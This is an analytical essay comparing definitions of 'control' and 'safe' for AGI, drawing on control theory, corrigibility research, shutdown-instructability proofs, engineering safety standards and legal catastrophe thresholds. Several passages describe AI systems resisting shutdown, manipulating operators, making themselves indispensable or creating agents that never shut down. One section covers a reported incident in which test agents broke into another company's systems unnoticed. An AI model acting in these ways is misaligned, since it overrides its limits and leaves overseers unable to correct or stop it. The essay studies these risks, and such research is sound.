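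Controllability also requires only that a suitable input exists, and the operator may have no way to find it. Suppose the operator can read the first variable but not the second. In the system with B = (1, 1), the readings never depend on the second variable's starting value, so the operator cannot work out the state (the system is "unobservable") and does not know which inputs to send. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, write that controllability is impossible without observability, but this system is controllable and unobservable. Their mistake is understandable, because controllability is of little use to an operator who does not know which inputs to send.

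Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, describes controllability as the capability to move a system around its entire configuration space, and considers control theory directly applicable to AGI. But the rank test covers only linear systems, and AI systems are nonlinear. We would also learn little about an AGI's safety from a proof that it was uncontrollable in Kalman's sense, because nobody needs to be able to put it into every possible state, including the ones in which it designs weapons. If the second variable in the system that failed the test halved at each step instead of doubling, we still couldn't control it, but it would shrink towards zero by itself. Kalman's definition is unsuitable for an impossibility proof because it is one of the strictest available.

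### Matching responses to disturbances

The British cybernetician Ross Ashby studied regulators, devices such as thermostats that are meant to hold something steady despite disturbances. Under his 1956 law of requisite variety, the number of responses available to a regulator limits how well it can do this. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states the law in logarithms. A system's variety is the logarithm of the number of its distinguishable states, and the variety left in the outcome is at least the environment's variety minus the regulator's.

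Suppose a regulator has four possible responses (2 bits of variety) to eight equally likely disturbances (log₂ 8 = 3 bits), and that for any fixed response, the eight disturbances would lead to eight different outcomes. Each response can then produce a particular outcome for at most one disturbance, so at most four disturbances can lead to the same outcome. The eight disturbances must therefore produce at least two outcomes. At best, the regulator turns four disturbances into one outcome and four into another, which leaves 3 − 2 = 1 bit uncontrolled.

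Brcic and Yampolskiy list the law as proved for a regulator with perfect information and infinite speed, which knows each disturbance and responds before it takes effect. A slower or worse-informed regulator cannot do better, so the minimum of 1 bit still holds. If the regulator has eight responses but its instrument shows only which half of the list the disturbance comes from, it has 1 bit of information, and at least 2 bits remain.

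The assumption about different outcomes matters much more. A roof has one response to eight kinds of weather, and the floor stays dry in all of them. Wang and colleagues leave this assumption out when they conclude that a regulator with fewer states than its environment cannot neutralise every disturbance. Without it, the conclusion doesn't follow, and neither does the popular inference that people cannot control a machine more complex than themselves. The variety that remains also may not matter to anyone. If the two outcomes are room temperatures of 19 and 21 degrees, the occupants may never notice the difference.

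Some other results from cybernetics rule out perfect control but leave adequate control possible. Yampolskiy quotes an argument about regulators that detect a disturbance only through their own errors. A thermostat, for example, detects cold weather only when the room cools. If it held the temperature perfectly constant, it would have no information about the cold and couldn't respond to it. Thermostats are therefore imperfect, but they heat houses well enough. In a summary of Yampolskiy's paper, von Wendt and Ellen cite the theorem that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates, and add that people can't model superintelligent systems. But Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the theorem is about optimal regulators, and a regulator can be good enough without being optimal.

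### Reaching the states somebody wants

By Brcic and Yampolskiy's own definition, system A controls system B if A can influence B to achieve A's desired subset of states. A "system" is any non-empty part of the universe, so A and B may each be a person, a company or a computer. The definition does not require A to be able to reach every state. If the operator of the two-variable system that failed Kalman's test wants the first variable to lie between 0 and 10 and doesn't care about the second, the operator has control under this definition.

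In this definition, a state is a condition of the universe, not only of B. A's desired subset of states could be "this car has stopped" or "no car hurts anyone in this city", and the owner of a car might be able to achieve only the first. The definition leaves the choice of subset to A, so a proof that uses the definition has to specify the subset.

The definition also takes A's desires as given. If a machine persuades its operators to want only things it would already have done if asked, they can still get it into every state they desire, so they count as in control. Brcic and Yampolskiy warn that control is not sufficient for safety, since people often make unsafe choices. But an operator whose choices come from the machine has a different problem, and it is doubtful that such an operator is in control at all.

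### Four ways to follow an order

Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control, each replacing more of the human's judgement with the AI's, and illustrates them with what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the hard shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and stops at a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

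He argues that none of the four can provide both safety and control with complete certainty. His argument against explicit control is modelled on the liar paradox, "This sentence is false". We can set it out as follows:

1. An AI is under explicit control only if it carries out every order its operator gives.
2. The operator can give the order "Disobey!", meaning "Do not carry out this order".
3. If the AI carries out this order, it thereby fails to carry it out.
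4. Therefore, the AI cannot carry out every order its operator can give, and no AI is under explicit control.

The argument is valid, but the self-reference in "Disobey!" adds nothing to it on either reading of "every order" in premise 1. Yampolskiy contrasts "Disobey!" with orders that are merely impossible to fulfil, such as "draw a four-sided triangle". If control requires an AI to carry out every order, the triangle order already shows that control is impossible, and the paradox is unnecessary. If control requires the AI to carry out only orders that something could carry out, neither order is a problem, because nothing could carry out either one.

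Brcic and Yampolskiy judge the proof similarly. They describe its conditions as degenerate and observe that it would apply equally to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human, and even to a person's control over himself. They also note that it covers only explicit control. For example, a car's lack of a coherent response to "Disobey!" doesn't prevent a passenger from being able to stop it.

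Yampolskiy has a separate argument against delegated control. He considers a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI should carry out what we would wish for if we knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy replies that these improved people would not be us, and that we are neither safe nor in control as long as the AI's values differ from ours. He adds that if its values were the same as ours, it would not be much use as an adviser. This last step is weak, because a doctor can share a patient's wish to recover and still be useful, since she knows more about medicine.

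Yampolskiy treats the remaining types, implicit and aligned control, as intermediate points that trade control against safety and guarantee neither, but he doesn't prove that every such point fails. A commenter on von Wendt and Ellen's summary made this objection and also complained that the arguments rely on "grossly non-central" meanings of the terms. The objection about the missing proof is fair, because the car that stops on the hard shoulder looks both safe and obedient, and an impossibility proof would have to cover that case.

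### Setting goals and achieving them

These definitions all start with the thing being controlled, whereas *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts with the person who wants something. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. The definition excludes travelling faster than light (not attainable), winning the lottery without cheating (not reliable) and making the sun rise (a foregone conclusion).

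Whoever sets the goals is an "entity", which may be a person, a company, all of humanity, or an AI that behaves as if it has goals. The "system" is whatever the entity uses to achieve them. Chin and colleagues identify four aspects of control, and one of their examples, a delivery company, illustrates all of them:

- The company must be able to set goals and reset them. If snow closes a road, it may send the parcels another way or give up on delivering them that day.
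- It needs a working control loop, in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes, over and over. (Remmelt Ellen and his collaborator Forrest Landry also describe control as a feedback loop.)
- It needs requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to deal with what goes wrong. Capacity that the company never uses does not count, just as a powerful heater is no help in a blizzard if its settings never let it run at full power.
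- The goals of its drivers must be sufficiently aligned with its own wherever the two meet. A driver's wish to learn the guitar in the evenings is irrelevant.

The last two can conflict. Letting drivers choose their own routes helps them cope with more road closures, but it also gives them more opportunities to act against the company's interests.

On this definition, people can lose control without any machine taking it. Chin and colleagues mention courts that receive a flood of AI-generated fake evidence. Judges could then lose the ability to decide cases reliably even if no AI had disobeyed anyone. People can also keep control without controlling any machine. They may still be in control of their food supply, for example, even if they cannot predict or correct an AI.

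This breadth makes the definition less precise. Chin and colleagues let the context and whoever sets the goal determine what "plausibly" and "reliably" mean. If the delivery company aims to deliver 95% of its parcels on time and manages 94%, it has lost control of that goal, but if it had aimed for 90%, it would still have control. A proof would need someone to fix the number in advance. The right to reset goals makes this harder, because people who have lost their work to machines could set themselves more modest goals and achieve them all. Chin and colleagues do list replacing productive goals with unproductive ones as a way to lose control, but an author who wants to use that in a proof must first say which goals are productive.

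### Being able to switch the machine off

A far narrower approach requires only that people can correct or stop the machine. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". They expect a rational agent to resist by default, since being switched off or reprogrammed would make it less likely to achieve its current goals. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, quote Soares and colleagues' four conditions for corrigibility. The AI must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

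Nayebi (2026) explains that this approach is attractive because nobody has to specify all of human value first. The programmers only need the AI to remain open to correction if it goes wrong. But the conditions use words such as "tendency" and "manipulate", which are too vague for a proof, so Carey and Everitt replace them with mathematical conditions.

Their model has five steps. The AI acts, a human decides whether to request shutdown, the AI responds, it shuts down or keeps running, and the human ends up better or worse off. A number U measures how well the human does, with 0 as the neutral level. An AI is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three requirements:

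- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the AI and any agents it has created shut down with probability 1.
- Vigilance: the AI ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever the expected value of U is lower if it continues than if it stops.
- Caution: the expected value of U if the AI stops is at least 0.

Carey and Everitt prove that the expected value of U is then at least 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient AI stops, so the AI continues only when that is at least as good as stopping. The human therefore does at least as well overall as if the AI always stopped, and caution ensures that always stopping would give an expected U of at least 0.

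For example, suppose a chatbot's user is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1 from further conversation, and shutdown is worth 0. If the user can tell which it will be and the chatbot obeys shutdown commands, the user gets 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so the expected value is 0.5.

Caution is meant to prevent an AI from making itself indispensable. For example, an AI might run a hospital badly, causing 50 units of harm, but have arranged things so that switching it off would cause 100. A vigilant human would leave it running, and the AI might be perfectly obedient, so caution is the only condition it fails.

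Carey and Everitt also define a weaker property, "shutdown alignment", which requires only that the AI stops whenever it should. One of their imaginary chatbots has this property even though its user is clearly not in control. It manipulates the user, works out what would benefit them, and does the opposite of what they ask. The user does well as long as their interests stay the same, but if they come to want only obedience, the expected value falls to −1. Obedience and vigilance together prevent this. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI has both exactly when the human does at least as well as under shutdown however the human's wants change, provided that the change doesn't make the human less vigilant.

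An exact definition also lets researchers check proposed designs. One design, called utility indifference, gives the AI a compensating reward when somebody requests shutdown, so that it gains nothing by preventing or provoking the request. An AI built this way does not try to stop people from pressing the shutdown button, but it doesn't prepare for shutdown either, so it may create other agents that never shut down and then be unable to obey.

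The definition still permits some manipulation. A shutdown-instructable AI could manipulate people into giving it more computing power while it cures cancer, because on balance they would be better off letting it continue. The requirements of vigilance and caution also refer to what is actually good for the human, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that anyone who could write that down could build an AI to maximise it. The mathematics is exact, but a proof about a real AI would still need a definition of human benefit. It would also need a definition of "shutdown", which is not obvious for a system that runs an electricity grid.

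### What the definitions disagree about

| Definition | Who has control | What they can do | For how long | Absolute or by degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman | Whoever sets the input | Move the system to any state | Long enough to arrive | Absolute |
| Ashby | A regulator | Reduce variety in the outcome | For each disturbance | By degree, in bits |
| Brcic and Yampolskiy | Any system | Achieve the states it desires | Not specified | Absolute |
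| Yampolskiy's explicit control | Whoever gives the orders | Have every order carried out | For each order | Absolute |
| Chin and colleagues | Any entity that sets goals | Set goals and achieve them | Continually | By degree |
| Soares and colleagues | The programmers | Correct the AI or turn it off | Through every self-modification | Absolute, with vague terms |
| Carey and Everitt | One particular human | Stop the AI when necessary, without harm | For each request | Absolute (probability 1) |

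The most important disagreement is whether control applies to the machine or to outcomes. Neither kind of control implies the other. An obedient AI may pollute a river before anyone notices, and a town may protect its river with filters that work regardless of what an AI upstream does. A proof that nobody can control an AGI's behaviour therefore does not show that nobody can control its effects, and the broader conclusion requires proving both.

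Whether an AI is under control depends on whose control is meant, because giving control to one person can take it away from another. Yampolskiy remarks that if a random user is allowed to control an AI, you are not controlling it. An AI that shuts down for its programmers meets Soares and colleagues' first condition, even if a city that depends on the AI has no say. Anyone who claims that "humanity" can or cannot control AGI has to specify which people give the orders and what happens when they disagree.

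People can also have control at one level and not at another. The delivery company controls when its parcels arrive but not how each driver takes a corner, and it would probably do worse if it tried. So anyone who objects to a method of control because it lets an AGI make millions of decisions nobody reviews must also show that some of those decisions affect a goal people care about, and that nothing else protects that goal.

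Questions of duration and degree are hard to separate. Chin and colleagues think that no entity has absolute control, because no control loop is perfect and no system can counteract every disturbance. If they are right, a proof that nobody can have absolute control over an AGI applies equally to a delivery company, and is no special reason for alarm. Yampolskiy answers that there is no such thing as partial safety when humanity's existence is at stake. This answer has some force over long periods. If control has a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance that it lasts a century is only about 37% (0.99^100). But if people learn from experience and halve the risk every year, the chance that control ever fails stays below 2%. An argument about the long run therefore needs a premise about how the risk changes, and we can't state that premise if we define control as all-or-nothing.

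### Three verdicts on one incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned days later that its agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. Did OpenAI have control of its agents during the attack?

Under Brcic and Yampolskiy's definition, whether OpenAI controlled the agents depends on which states it desired and on what "can" means. If it wanted the agents to stop, it had control, because it presumably could have stopped them. If it wanted nobody outside the test to be harmed, it had control only in the sense that it could have acted in time if it had known. After the break-in, it could no longer achieve that outcome by influencing the agents.

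The answer is clearer under Chin and colleagues' definition. OpenAI had a plausible goal, to test the agents without affecting outsiders, and did not achieve it. A single failure does not prove a loss of control, since even a reliable system sometimes fails. But OpenAI's control loop was not working, because OpenAI did not sense what its agents were doing until the attack was over, and the agents' behaviour was not aligned with its goal. So it lost control of that goal, though not necessarily of larger ones such as staying in business. Hugging Face also lost control of its goal of keeping intruders out, although it had never controlled the agents.

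Carey and Everitt's three requirements give different results for this incident. It isn't evidence of disobedience, because no agent refused a request to shut down. Caution was probably satisfied too, because stopping a test rarely does much harm. For vigilance, Carey and Everitt calculate the value of letting the AI continue from what it will actually do, even if its overseer doesn't know what that is. If the agents were likely to attack, a vigilant overseer would have stopped them. Nobody did, so on that assumption vigilance failed and the agents were not shutdown instructable, even if they would have shut down when asked.

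Two people might therefore agree about everything that happened but disagree about whether OpenAI lost control. One judges control by outcomes, while the other judges it by obedience and points out that OpenAI could have switched the agents off at any moment. But an agent's obedience doesn't protect outsiders while its operator doesn't know there is anything to stop.

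## What have researchers meant by "safe"?

People want control over a machine mainly because they want to be safe from it. Engineers had to define "safe" for bridges, ships and reactors long before anyone worried about AGI, and AI researchers have mostly borrowed from those definitions or reacted against them.

### Freedom from unacceptable risk

Many engineers use the definition in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international bodies for people who write technical standards. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The terms behind this phrase have definitions of their own:

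- Harm is injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.
- Risk is the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be.
- Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society.

A lift that injures one passenger in a hundred million journeys can therefore be safe. ISO/IEC warn that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, so they advise writers to avoid the word where possible and name the objective instead, as in "slip resistant floor-covering" rather than "safe floor-covering". An AI company could follow this advice by writing that its chatbot refuses to explain how to make nerve gas.

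Because this definition depends on what society accepts, a product can stop being safe without changing. ISO/IEC want committees to review the tolerable level of risk when new technology makes improvements affordable, so a car without airbags could be safe in 1960 and unsafe today. The definition also makes it hard to call something unsafe but worth the risk. A dying patient may reasonably accept an experimental operation that kills half the people who have it. If society tolerates that risk, the operation counts as safe under this definition, even though the surgeon wouldn't call it safe.

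Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in complex systems, defines safety as freedom from accidents or losses, with no mention of tolerance. A US definition in a glossary from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, is stricter still and requires freedom from the conditions that can cause death, injury or damage. A kitchen knife is safe by Leveson's definition as long as nobody gets hurt, but it is never safe by the US one, because it can always cut somebody.

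Leveson's concept of safety is absolute, while ISO/IEC's is relative to a level of risk. An advantage of the absolute concept is that a reactor can't become safe just because people decide to accept more deaths. But hardly anything people use stays free of accidents forever, and a proof that no AGI could do so would apply equally to aeroplanes. Everyday usage seems closer to the relative concept. In *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security* (2015), Boholm, Möller and Hansson found that people often say "safer", and took this as evidence against an all-or-nothing reading of "safe". The evidence is suggestive at most, since people also call one glass "emptier" than another, even though "empty" means having nothing inside.

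### Why a low estimate may not be enough

Risk analysts often use "risk" to mean the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this use of the word to a 1975 study of reactor safety, and reports that some analysts accept no other meaning. Under this definition, a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing fifty people is as large a risk as a 1-in-20 chance of killing one, because the expected number of deaths is 0.05 in both cases.

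In *Safety is more than the antonym of risk* (2006), the philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson argue that safety depends on the severity of the harm, its probability, and epistemic uncertainty, which is how much we don't know about the danger. If risk means expected deaths, then on their view safety is not simply its opposite, because a design with fewer expected deaths could be less safe if we know less about its dangers.

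Suppose that engineers expect each of two emergency valves to fail once in 1,000 uses. The old valve has failed about 1,000 times in a million uses. The new one has never been used outside the laboratory. Its designers are 99% sure that it fails once in 10,000 uses, but they see a 1% chance that a hidden defect makes it fail in 9% of uses. The average of these two rates, weighted by their probabilities, is about one failure in 1,000 uses (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.09 ≈ 0.001).

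Over 100 uses, we expect 0.1 failures from either valve. But the old valve has less than one chance in ten million of failing five times or more, while the new one has about one chance in a hundred, because the defect, if it exists, causes repeated failures. A factory that can survive one failure but not five should choose the old valve.

A risk analyst could reply that a better calculation would include how bad five failures would be, and would then favour the old valve without mentioning uncertainty separately. This is right, but it depends on the example's figures of 1% and 9%, and engineers seldom have such figures. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, points out that nobody can put a meaningful number on how people will react to an untested machine. For example, some drivers respond to better brakes by driving faster. A calculation also can't easily allow for the possibility that it is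 wrong.

Hansson imagines a shipbuilder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The risk analysis puts the chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save, and the money would save far more lives elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculations may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. The Titanic had enough lifeboats for only about half of those on board because people believed its watertight compartments made it unsinkable.

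The argument is a reason not to rely on a low estimate of risk, but it includes no rule for when the engineer can stop adding safeguards. Calculations about the lifeboats may also be wrong, as may those about any backup for the lifeboats. Extra barriers also help less than they seem to if one event can defeat them all. If three safety valves each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, all three would fail at once only once in a billion uses. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry notes that a single fire could destroy all three if they are in the same hall. An AI company that uses copies of one model to monitor each other has the same problem, since the copies share any hidden defect.

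In his thesis, *Safety and decision-making*, Möller argues that principles of safety engineering such as these make full sense only if safety includes reducing uncertainty as well as risk. In *Analysing Safety*, Möller (2005) goes further and concludes that strictly objective safety is unattainable because every evaluation of risk is an estimate. He proposes a concept of safety that depends on shared knowledge.

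If safety depends on what people know about a system, a valve becomes less safe when an inspector finds that somebody falsified its test records, even though the metal hasn't changed. Most people would probably say that the valve had been unsafe all along and the inspector only discovered it. Both usages are reasonable, but a proof has to keep to one of them. Even if someone proved that nobody can ever know an AGI to be safe, some AGI might still be safe.

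The risk scientist Terje Aven replied to Möller, Hansson and Peterson that safety is still the opposite of risk, as long as risk includes uncertainty. Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018) accept seven general definitions of risk in the *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*. One defines risk as uncertainty about and severity of an activity's consequences for something humans value. They also offer several ways to describe a risk, including a triplet (C′, Q, K), where C′ is the consequences, Q is a measure of uncertainty (usually a probability), and K is the background knowledge behind both, including how strong it is. The two valves have the same C′ and the same Q for a single use, but the background knowledge K is much weaker for the new valve, so it has a greater risk and is less safe.

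Aven and his opponents agree about the valves, so their dispute is largely about the word "risk". Both usages leave a harder problem. Suppose a third valve has been used a million times and failed in 2 of every 1,000 uses. Its failure rate is double the estimate for the untested valve, but engineers know far more about it. Listing severity, probability and knowledge doesn't settle which valve is safer, because nobody has said how much extra knowledge makes up for a higher probability of failure. Counting expected deaths would at least always produce an answer.

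### The aim of a field

*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI. ISO/IEC used the same definition, without the mention of AI, in the first edition of their guide. Habli emphasises the word "use" because safety depends on the whole system around an algorithm. A program that reads medical scans might be safe where doctors check its results and unsafe in a hospital that bought the program because it had too few doctors.

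"AI safety" is also the name of a research field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the Safety Conception, which says that a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. By this definition, the field includes work on biased hiring software and on AI that could help terrorists, but not work on AI that would help people flourish or much of the work on who may legitimately hold power over others through AI.

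Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare this with two narrower conceptions of the field. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field to catastrophic harms from future systems, and the Engineering Conception limits it to research that uses the methods of safety engineering. They judge a concept by how well it serves its purposes, a method called conceptual engineering that is closely related to Carnap's explication. They want the concept of AI safety to explain why the field's central research programmes belong together, and to help reduce the harms that AI causes.

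They argue that the Catastrophic Conception serves the first purpose badly because most technical research uses existing models and applies to small harms as much as large ones. For example, the text in a language model's training data leads it to produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs. The Engineering Conception excludes philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power, although that work has been central to the field.

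For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the conceptions. They conclude that the community that ranks projects purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent should prevent the most, because the others automatically give less priority to some useful work. This nearly follows from how the communities are described, but adopting a concept doesn't make anyone's rankings accurate. Real funders might neglect catastrophes because they are hard to study, and a separate field would then protect research on them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that this research would still get priority if it deserved it, though they suspect it deserves no more than other work on harm.

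The Safety Conception can't define "safe" in a theorem about AGI, though it may be a good way to organise research. It classifies research projects, whereas the theorem needs a property of AI systems in operation. A project that aims to reduce harm can fail, and a company with no safety researchers can build a harmless system. Applying the aim directly to systems doesn't give us a property either, because "reduce" sets no threshold. Researchers who cut the deaths a system causes from 1,000 a year to 900 have reduced harm, but nobody would call the system safe.

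### More kinds of harm, and milder ones

People also now discuss more kinds of harm under the name of safety. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) call this change "concept creep", a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. One of Haslam's examples is the word "bullying", which psychologists in the 1970s used to mean repeated, intentional aggression by children against weaker children. The word has since spread downwards to milder behaviour, such as unrepeated or unintentional acts, and outwards to new kinds, such as aggression among adults at work.

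Fearnley and Habli start from safety engineering, where the main concerns were severe harm to human health and damage to property or the environment. They find that "safety" in AI now also covers milder effects on people's mood and mental wellbeing, for instance from chatbots that users come to depend on. It also includes injustices such as discrimination and the erosion of democracy, as well as existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation.

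Existential risk fits this account only in part. Death has always been the clearest case of harm to health, so a machine that kills everyone causes a familiar kind of harm on a much larger scale. Fearnley and Habli's argument is stronger for the loss of human agency, which they also count as an existential risk, because people can lose agency without being injured.

They take no side on whether the widening is good overall. The wider meaning encourages developers to look for harms they would have missed and to specify which ones they have dealt with. But critics complain that the word now covers too much. After the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas said its declaration had stretched the concept to "pretty much all values under the sun".

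Widening the list of harms makes "safe" a stricter term, because a system has to avoid more things to qualify. A chatbot that makes lonely people lonelier can be safe if only deaths count as harms, but may not be if loneliness counts too. If someone proved that no AGI can be safe, but counted every lowering of anyone's mood as a harm, an AGI might still never injure anyone.

### Soares's bar

Nate Soares, lead author of *Corrigibility*, uses a much more lenient definition. He counts an AGI as safe if deploying it has at most a 50% chance of killing over a billion people, so an AGI that was certain to kill 900 million would count as safe.

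Soares isn't recommending such a machine. He expects humanity to destroy itself with AGI as things stand, and he thinks that anyone who could get the chance of disaster down to 50% could probably get it much lower. He compares this to a circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time. If engineers run the circuit 10,000 times independently, the majority answer is right about 98% of the time. But nobody can deploy the first AGI 10,000 times. Soares may be right that reaching 50% takes most of the knowledge needed to do far better, but this is a prediction about research, and the comparison with a circuit doesn't support it.

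He adds that the AGI has to be useful enough to end the period in which somebody could destroy the world with AI. Otherwise, developers could meet the standard by building something too weak to matter. He also regards safety in this sense as only one part of making the future go well.

An impossibility proof that used Soares's definition of "safe" would show that every AGI is more likely than not to kill over a billion people. This would be a strong result, because an AGI that fails his test also fails any stricter one. Such a strong result would be hard to prove, and Soares doubts that people will be able to prove much about AGIs.

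### Six questions for a definition

Hansson observes that a designer first has to ask "safe against what?" People hold a bridge's designers responsible if it collapses, but not usually if somebody jumps from it or commits a crime in the dark space underneath. A usable definition of "safe" for an AGI has to answer this question and five others.

- What is safe: a model, a deployment of it, or the world? Suppose that 1,000 companies run the same model, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster this year. Every deployment might count as safe, but the chance of at least one disaster is about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000).
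- For whom? A self-driving car can protect its passengers at the expense of pedestrians.
- Against what? Aven and colleagues note that people sometimes limit "safety" to unintentional events and use "security" for deliberate acts by intelligent actors. On that usage, an AGI that killed us on purpose would be a failure of security, and a definition of safety might not cover it.
- Over what period? A machine that is harmless for a year may not be harmless for a century.
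- At what probability? The answer may be zero, a number above zero, or a different number for each degree of harm.
- On what evidence? An estimate of 1% may come from a million recorded uses or from one expert's guess.

| Question | ISO/IEC | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| What is safe? | A product, process, service or system, including foreseeable misuse | The deployment of an AGI |
| For whom? | Users and others affected, including vulnerable people | Humanity as a whole |
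| Against what? | Injury, ill health, and damage to property or the environment | More than a billion deaths |
| Over what period? | From production to disposal | Not specified |
| At what probability? | Whatever society tolerates for harm of that severity | At most 50% |
| On what evidence? | A documented risk assessment | Good reason for belief, without proof |

ISO/IEC don't specify the probability because their guide has to cover everything from helmets to power stations. In its vocabulary for electrical energy storage systems, IEC likewise advises defining intolerable risk case by case. A committee writing a standard for robot taxis could set a maximum number of deaths per billion kilometres, and an engineer could then try to prove that a particular taxi stays within it.

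Soares's definition gives a probability but no time period. If an AGI has a 0.69% chance each year of killing more than a billion people, it is safe by his definition over a century, when the chance is just under 50%, but not over two centuries, when the chance is 75%. Whether the AGI counts as safe depends as much on the evidence used to estimate the probability. If one laboratory estimates the chance at 40% and another at 60%, they will disagree about whether the AGI is safe until they agree on what should count as evidence for either estimate.

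## Why does "does not cause catastrophe" not say what safety is?

Soares's definition is negative, meaning that it describes a safe AGI only by what it must not do. Under the most general negative definition, an AI is safe if it does not cause catastrophe. This definition is appealing because people can accept it without first agreeing on what a good future looks like. It faces five objections, which weaken some of its uses much more than others.

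### The switched-off machine

If "safe" means "does not cause catastrophe", then a machine that nobody has switched on is safe, and so is a brick. But someone who wants a safe AI also wants it to do something useful, which this definition does not require.

This complaint is partly about usefulness, since an unplugged saw is safe but useless. An author can address it by keeping the definition of "safe" and making the claim more specific, for example that some AGI can run a hospital without causing catastrophe. Without a condition like this, an AGI in a locked cupboard is enough to prove that some AGI can be safe. The same example refutes the claim that no AGI can be safe, so an author who wants to prove that claim has to restrict it to machines in operation.

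Excluding idle machines doesn't solve the whole problem, because the definition treats all machines that avoid catastrophe alike. Suppose one AI halves a hospital's waiting times, another doubles them, and a third keeps every patient sedated to prevent falls. None of them causes a catastrophe, so all three count as safe under the definition. The definition does pick out a set of machines, since never entering a set of states is logically the same as staying in its complement, but that set includes machines that most people would call unsafe.

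Switching an AI off isn't always harmless. If an AI runs a city's water supply and no engineer remembers how to run the system by hand, people may die when the AI stops. Whether the switched-off AI causes those deaths depends on what "cause" means.

### Where catastrophe begins

"Catastrophe" is vague, because no particular number of deaths marks its lower limit. Lawmakers and companies have dealt with this by choosing numbers.

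California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An official analysis by the California State Assembly gives the same figures. So does the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which does not count a fall in share value as a loss of property. Enforcement of the RAISE Act begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

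OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, sets a much higher threshold. It covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

| Standard | People | Money | Just below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion of property damage in one incident | 50 deaths and $1 billion of damage |
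| RAISE Act | The same | The same, not counting lost share value | 50 deaths, $1 billion of damage and a stock market crash |
| Preparedness Framework | "Thousands" dead or gravely injured | "Hundreds of billions" of dollars of economic damage | 1,999 deaths and $199 billion of damage, if the plurals mean at least two |

Engineers often set the threshold far lower. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for regulating high-risk AI, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard classes any accident with multiple deaths as "catastrophic" and one with a single death as "critical". Two deaths can therefore count as a catastrophe under that standard, while 50 do not under California's law and 1,999 may not under OpenAI's definition.

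The numbers have also changed. An earlier California State Assembly analysis shows that a draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, and *Guide to the RAISE Act* gives 100 or more for New York's original version. Lawmakers in both states later halved the figure, without any new discovery about catastrophes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* referred to severe harm or death of "many individuals", which the company changed to "thousands" in 2025.

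OpenAI now uses two thresholds at once. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves legal purposes, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. An incident that killed 500 people would exceed the first threshold but not the Preparedness Framework's, which is higher. The higher threshold may change, because OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework in August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI was still using that framework on 1 September to classify its new model, Astra, according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

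Under the two state laws, a catastrophic risk must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. Suppose a model advises a city's engineers on water treatment, and they check its advice carefully but miss an error that kills 10,000 people. This is not a catastrophic risk under either law, because the model has done none of these things.

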